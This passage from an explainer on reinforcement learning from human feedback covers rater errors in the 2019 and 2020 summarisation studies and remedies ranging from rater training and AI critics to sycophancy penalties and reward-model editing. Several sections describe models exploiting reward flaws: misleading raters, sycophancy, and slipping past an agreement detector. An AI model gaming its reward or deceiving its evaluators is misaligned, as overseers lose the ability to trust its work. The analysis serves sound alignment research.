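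One reply is that summarisation may not need such a large change. Tan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another, such as correctness against length in maths homework. Another reply is to keep preferences as the target, but to use the preferences people would have if they were better informed or had thought for longer. Tan and colleagues consider this a partial solution because it deals with factual mistakes but not with cases where someone's values change and neither the old nor the new preference is better informed.

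Replacing preferences with agreed standards does not solve the identification problem either. People would still have to judge whether an output met the standard, and if they all used the same shortcut, their labels would look the same as if they had applied the standard correctly.

### Evidence from outside the labels

To call a preference an error, people need a standard that doesn't come from the labels, a statement of whose standard it is, and evidence that the preferred output falls short of it. Given Siththaranjan and colleagues' results, they also need to know what each rater was trying to judge.

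The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues met all these conditions. A benchmark determined whether each program worked, and the raters' pay gave them the same goal as the researchers, so approving a faulty program was a mistake by both the raters' and the researchers' standards.

The evidence that the 2019 Reddit raters made errors is less complete, because their instructions never told them to prefer rewording. It supports calling their choices errors by the researchers' standard, but it doesn't show whether the raters would have agreed.

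To find out whether raters chose copied summaries by mistake, researchers could show them what a copy had left out and ask them to choose again. Raters who switched would have made a mistake by their own standard, while those who kept the copy would disagree with the designers. Ziegler and colleagues do not report running such a test.

Even that test would rely on the second answer being better than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one experiment in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side, and another in which the order of the questions affected the values people expressed. A rater who switches may have noticed a real omission or only worked out which summary the researcher wanted.

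## What has been tried against it

After the 2019 experiments, OpenAI changed how it recruited, trained and supervised its raters. Researchers have since changed raters' tasks, given part of the job to language models, and corrected the reward after raters have finished. These remedies reduce different parts of the error, and some do not correct the mistakes that raters share.

### Training the raters

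For their 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few people to do the same, and discussed the cases where they disagreed. They then wrote instructions for a larger group.

The new raters came from Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge. They started with paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Raters were paid by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by rushing.

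Before seeing a post, raters read the summaries and wrote down what they took each one to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story might miss. It probably also made the copying shortcut less tempting, because raters couldn't recognise words copied from a post they hadn't read, and they would find it harder to excuse a summary that opened with an unexplained "he". Raters then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was.

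The researchers collected these judgements in large batches and retrained their models in between. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters and show them where they differed. They also answered some questions themselves, ran a chat room and office hours, and dismissed the weakest performers. To check whether raters' standards were drifting, they had raters compare a supervised model's summaries with the references in most batches. The results stayed roughly constant.

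In 2019, Scale judged its freelancers mostly by whether they agreed with other raters. The 2020 procedure gave much more weight to agreement with the researchers, which can reveal a shortcut that all the raters share.

### What the agreement figures show

Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points) on pairs of summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points) on the same kind of pairs, which is about the same rate given the standard errors. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that raters and researchers agreed 73% of the time across the whole training set.

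The 2020 figures aren't directly comparable with the 38% agreement measured on Reddit in 2019, so they don't show that agreement doubled. Raters in 2019 chose among four summaries instead of two, so guessing gave 25% agreement instead of 50%. Someone who knew the researcher's choice half the time and guessed the rest of the time would agree on 75% of pairs but 62.5% of sets of four. The 2020 figures also leave out comparisons where either person had no preference.

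A safer test is to compare the figures within each study. In 2019, two raters agreed with each other more often than a rater agreed with a researcher (46% against 38%), which suggested that the raters shared a habit. In 2020 the order was reversed on the pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with agreement of about 69% between two raters and 77% between a rater and a researcher. This is the best evidence that the new procedure reduced systematic rater bias, at least by the researchers' standard.

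Training raters to imitate the researchers can't remove a mistake that the researchers make too. The researchers' standard also came partly from discussion. They agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed.

### Voting and filtering

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgement per comparison. Where they had enough repeat judgements, taking the most common answer from three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each rater had independently matched the researcher with a probability of 72%, the majority would have matched 81% of the time. The gain may have been smaller because raters shared some mistakes, because some pairs were harder than others, or because the researchers were inconsistent.

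Majority voting cancels out careless errors but strengthens a shared preference. If each labeler chooses the copy 60% of the time, as in the earlier example, a majority of three labelers would choose it about 65% of the time, and the best-fitting reward gap would rise from 0.41 to 0.61.

Filtering the data generally made the reward model less accurate. Judgements that raters were unsure about were less useful than confident ones, but still worth keeping. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not help either. Noisy labels still carry some information, and removing them leaves less data without correcting the errors that the remaining raters share.

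Shapira and colleagues also suggest having different people write the prompts and judge the answers, and conjecture that this would produce less sycophantic models. A person who does both may favour an answer that repeats their own misconception. The thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT are an extreme case of one person doing both, since the user who states an opinion also rates the reply.

### Whether the raters still preferred copying

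In the news test described earlier, Stiennon and colleagues took two summaries from the same model and counted how often raters chose the one that shared more word pairs with the source. They ran the same test on Reddit posts and on their reward models.

| Source of both summaries | Raters chose the one that copied more | 6.7-billion-parameter reward model did |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3-billion supervised model | 58.0% ± 1.2 | 55.5% ± 2.2 |
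| Reddit, 6.7-billion supervised model | 56.4% ± 0.6 | 58.0% ± 1.2 |
| Reddit, 6.7-billion feedback-trained model | 52.7% ± 2.1 | 53.4% ± 2.2 |
| News, 6.7-billion supervised model | 49.6% ± 1.4 | 51.7% ± 1.4 |

When supervised models wrote the summaries of Reddit posts, raters still tended to prefer the ones that copied more. The researchers had the same tendency. For the feedback-trained model's summaries, the preference was too small to distinguish from chance.

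The larger model's copying did not grow during reinforcement learning. On Reddit, the share of copied word pairs fell from 48.9% to 46.0%. The smaller model's share rose from 49.0% to 53.3%, a slight increase compared with 2019, when the feedback-only model went from copying 4% of its Reddit sentences to copying 71%. (The two studies measured copying differently, so only the direction and rough size of the changes are comparable.)

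If raters had been rewarding copying itself, a 56% preference could have multiplied the odds of a copied summary by about 170, according to the earlier formula and the KL penalty of 0.05 that the researchers used. The larger model's results make more sense if raters wanted accuracy and copied summaries happened to be more accurate. A model that could write accurate paraphrases could then satisfy those raters without copying more.

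### What else changed in 2020

Better rater management can't take all the credit, because Stiennon and colleagues changed much more than the raters:

- They started reinforcement learning from a supervised model. In 2019, the combined model had the same kind of start and copied only 6% of its Reddit sentences, even though it was trained on the old raters' choices.
- Their models had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 774 million in 2019, and could probably paraphrase more accurately.
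- They used the cleaner set of posts and references described earlier.
- Raters compared two summaries at a time instead of four.
- The instructions set out six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style.

The new instructions alone could have made a large difference. Under the 2019 instructions for Reddit, only inaccuracy made a summary bad. In the 2020 instructions, accuracy came third, and a copied opening that left out the poster's question would fail on both essence and purpose, so even a careless rater would have had a reason to reject it.

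Starting from a supervised model had already kept copying low in 2019, so the low copying rate in 2020 is weak evidence about the raters. The agreement figures and the raters' low scores for copied openings are better evidence. To separate the causes, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once on each group's judgements, with the same posts and instructions. Stiennon and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

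### Asking raters about particular flaws

To make a single choice, each rater must weigh one fault against another. Stiennon and colleagues publish a hard case in which a woman is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she worries about crying in front of her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridal party.

Summary A mentions the dresses and the bridal party but wrongly says that she has doubts about trying dresses on. Summary B is accurate but misses most of the post, saying only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law. Four raters chose A and three chose B. All seven may have noticed the same faults and weighed them differently.

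In some of the 2020 evaluations, raters also scored accuracy, coverage and coherence separately. Those scores showed that the copied openings of Reddit posts were accurate but incomplete, which a simple vote against them could not have shown.

Separate scores let designers decide how much coverage is worth compared with accuracy, so they can correct for raters who weigh the two differently. The scores themselves can still be wrong, since a rater could give every copied sentence full marks for accuracy without reading it. The 2020 models learned from overall comparisons, so the study doesn't show what training on separate scores would have done.

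### Help from a critic

Another approach is to point out flaws that the rater might miss. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), OpenAI trained language models to write criticisms of summaries. People who saw these criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working without them. The models also helped people find flaws in summaries that humans had written to mislead.

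OpenAI moved on to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. Some of the model's criticisms described bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model found about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms.

Critics can reduce rater errors that come from not seeing a problem. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, for example, a critic might have found the input on which a plausible program failed. A critic would help less with a rater who knows that a copied summary omits the main point and chooses it anyway.

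The critics in the 2024 study were also trained with RLHF, so if people reward criticism that merely sounds convincing, a critic could learn to mislead raters, much as the models in Wen and colleagues' experiments did. Researchers can partly guard against this by testing critics on planted errors, where they know the right answer.

### Written rules and AI judges

A developer can also replace raters with a language model that applies written rules. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used a model to choose the less harmful answer according to a list of principles, but still used human comparisons to train for helpfulness. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for this kind of feedback, because it can avoid inheriting the raters' biases.

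An AI judge doesn't get tired or rush, but it has learned from human text and often from human preferences. The commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured sycophantic answers more than people did, so using one of them as the judge could make that bias worse.

Rubrics give the judge less freedom by breaking a task into separate criteria. The judge checks each criterion, and the training program combines the results into a reward. Designers can see which criteria an answer met, but the rubric rewards only what they remembered to include. A judge that faithfully applied the 2019 list of faults for Reddit would have marked a summary down only for adding information, so it would have given a copied opening a perfect mark. It would have made the same error as the raters, even without using a shortcut.

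Lamparth and colleagues developed the theory in *Reward Bias Substitution* to study corrections to rewards, and it covers rubric-based scores as well as ordinary reward models. With either kind of score, a policy can exploit a correlation between the criteria and an unwanted trait.

### Penalising agreement

Instead of correcting the raters, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the learned reward. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 when answer $y$ agrees with the user's false belief in prompt $x$, and 0 otherwise. On prompts that contain a false belief, the corrected reward is

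$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)A(x,y).$$

The penalty has to be just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common than it was in the base policy. As before, let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ for answers with and without the habit. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, and a penalty of $\lambda$ multiplies them by a further $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. Setting the product to 1 gives

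$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

The maximum ensures that the penalty is zero if training would not have increased agreement anyway.

Shapira and colleagues prove that among all policies that meet this condition, the one trained on the corrected reward is closest to the ordinary RLHF policy in KL divergence. The penalty lowers every agreeing answer's score by the same amount, so better agreeing answers keep their advantage over worse ones.

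The formula also applies to copying. In the earlier example, copies scored 0.41 points above rewordings, and training raised the copying rate from 8% to 83%. The required penalty is 0.41, which brings the rate back to 8%.

A cruder penalty could do much more than intended. In the example where every copy scores 1, 1% of rewordings score 1.4 and the rest score 0, copies lead by 0.99 points on average. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the required penalty is only 0.06, because the best rewordings outscore the copies. Subtracting the full 0.99 would almost eliminate copying.

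Returning to the base policy's rate can be wrong. The penalty discards useful information if copies really are better, and a rate of 8% may still be too high if they are worse. The formula prevents amplification, but it is impossible to tell from the comparisons which part of the reward gap was rater error.

The penalty also needs a detector for agreement and a way to identify prompts that contain a false belief. Shapira and colleagues suggest a language-model judge, a small trained classifier, or a probe that reads the model's internal activity. All of these make mistakes, and a policy could learn to exploit those mistakes, for instance by endorsing a belief so softly that the detector classifies the answer as neutral.

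Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derive a version with a single $\lambda$ for all prompts. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection. Nobody has yet tested the researchers' exact correction end to end. The researchers describe it as theoretical and leave open whether it preserves more of RLHF's benefits than simpler penalties do.

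### Editing a trained reward model

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) corrects a finished reward model by adjusting only its last layer. That layer turns the model's representation of an answer, a list of numbers $h$, into a score $w \cdot h + b$. The method changes the weights $w$ so that the score depends less on selected traits.

The researchers chose seven traits in advance: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. They trained a separate network to detect each trait in the reward model's representations, using natural differences between answers and, for most traits, rewritten answers with more or less of the trait. For trait $a$, they found a direction $C_a$ along which the representation tends to change as the trait increases. The edited weights are

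$$w_a = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C_a}{C_a \cdot C_a}\,C_a,$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With $\lambda = 1$, moving the representation along $C_a$ no longer changes the score at all.

For a new set of answers, the method ranks the traits by how strongly they affect the reward and how much the edit would change it. This step needs no human preferences. One version applies a single edit, and another, BiasReducer-M, combines several.

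Liu and colleagues tested five public reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average percentage of pairs in which the models chose the right answer. It also includes results for further training on augmented preference data, for comparison.

| Test | Original models | Further training | BiasReducer-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5 | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 50.8 |
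| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.9 |

The largest gain, 18 points, was on Arena-StyleConflict, a set of 1,000 pairs in which one answer is at least 30% longer and has at least as much formatting, but the human voter preferred the other. A reward model that scores longer answers higher will do badly on such pairs, and almost any reduction in that bias will raise its accuracy. The test contains no pairs in which voters chose the longer answer, so it can't show whether the edit made the model worse at predicting those votes. Even after editing, the models averaged about the accuracy of guessing.

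The test also treats the voters as right. It therefore measures errors in predicting human preferences, not errors in the preferences themselves.

The same limitation affects the strength of the edits. For each trait, Liu and colleagues chose the value of $\lambda$ that changed the scores most without reducing accuracy on the original preference labels by more than a fixed amount. If a reward model rewards confidence more than its raters do, an edit can remove the excess with little loss of accuracy. But if the raters themselves overvalue confidence, removing that preference makes the model worse at predicting their choices, and the accuracy limit may prevent the edit. The method is therefore better suited to correcting reward-model error than labeler-preference failure.

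The researchers also trained two chat models against one of the edited reward models. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge the results:

| Chat model and reward | Quality, 1–10 | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
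| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Both models were less wordy and less sycophantic with the edited reward than with the original, and their judged quality was similar or better. However, another language model made these judgements, so human raters might judge the answers differently.

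### When the pressure moves to another trait

Removing one bias can make another more common, as happened with confidence in the length-penalty experiment described earlier. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four models at each setting. The loss of accuracy on open-ended questions did not appear on a standard multiple-choice test, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed it.

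The best-policy formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has three ways of answering and the reward model scores them as follows, with $\beta = 0.2$:

| Kind of answer | Share before training | Reward | Share after training | Reward with length penalty | Share after penalised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and careful | 40% | 1.0 | 96% | 0 | 14% |
| Short and overconfident | 10% | 0.6 | 3% | 0.6 | 69% |
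| Short and careful | 50% | 0 | 1% | 0 | 17% |

The length penalty removes the long answers' advantage but doesn't change the score for overconfidence, so overconfident answers then have the highest reward. A test of the reward model on a fixed set of answers would show that length no longer raised the score and that confidence raised it no more than before.

If the base model never gave overconfident answers, the same penalty would leave the other two kinds with equal rewards, and training would keep their original mix. The two cases differ in what the policy can produce, but they use the same reward model, so a fixed test of that model can't distinguish them.

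Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general result. They compare training with and without a correction, and classify the outcome by its effect on the true reward and on other unwanted traits:

| Change in true reward | Other unwanted traits stay the same | Another unwanted trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Success with a side effect |
| No change | No real effect | Neutral substitution |
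| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

No score calculated only on a fixed test set can reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer in the set. Adding more test questions of the same kind doesn't help. Testing the trained policy's own answers helps, provided the testers also measure the other traits.

A survey of 30 published correction methods found none that reported enough evidence to certify success. Some of the methods may have worked, but the published results can't rule out failure. For future work, the survey recommends optimising at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, then reporting changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness.

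Liu and colleagues report training results for two chat models, including length, sycophancy and overall quality, but their table does not include a measure of expressed confidence, which increased when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.

### Biases that nobody has named

All of these corrections to the reward require someone to decide which trait is unwanted. The penalty from Shapira and colleagues needs a definition of agreement before a detector can look for it. BiasReducer works from a list of seven traits, and copying from the source isn't on it. If BiasReducer had been applied to the 2019 reward model with that list unchanged, none of its edits would have targeted the main problem.

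Testing for side effects catches only the faults that testers think to check. Stiennon and colleagues found that their larger reward model preferred a post's title to the same title printed twice only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller one. They measured this fault by testing repeated titles, but a policy trained against the reward may exploit faults that no tester has thought of.

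Researchers can compare raters' choices with their own without knowing in advance what the bias is. In 2019, a large disagreement over the trained model's summaries would have warned the researchers that something was wrong, but they would still have had to read the disputed summaries to discover that the problem was copying.
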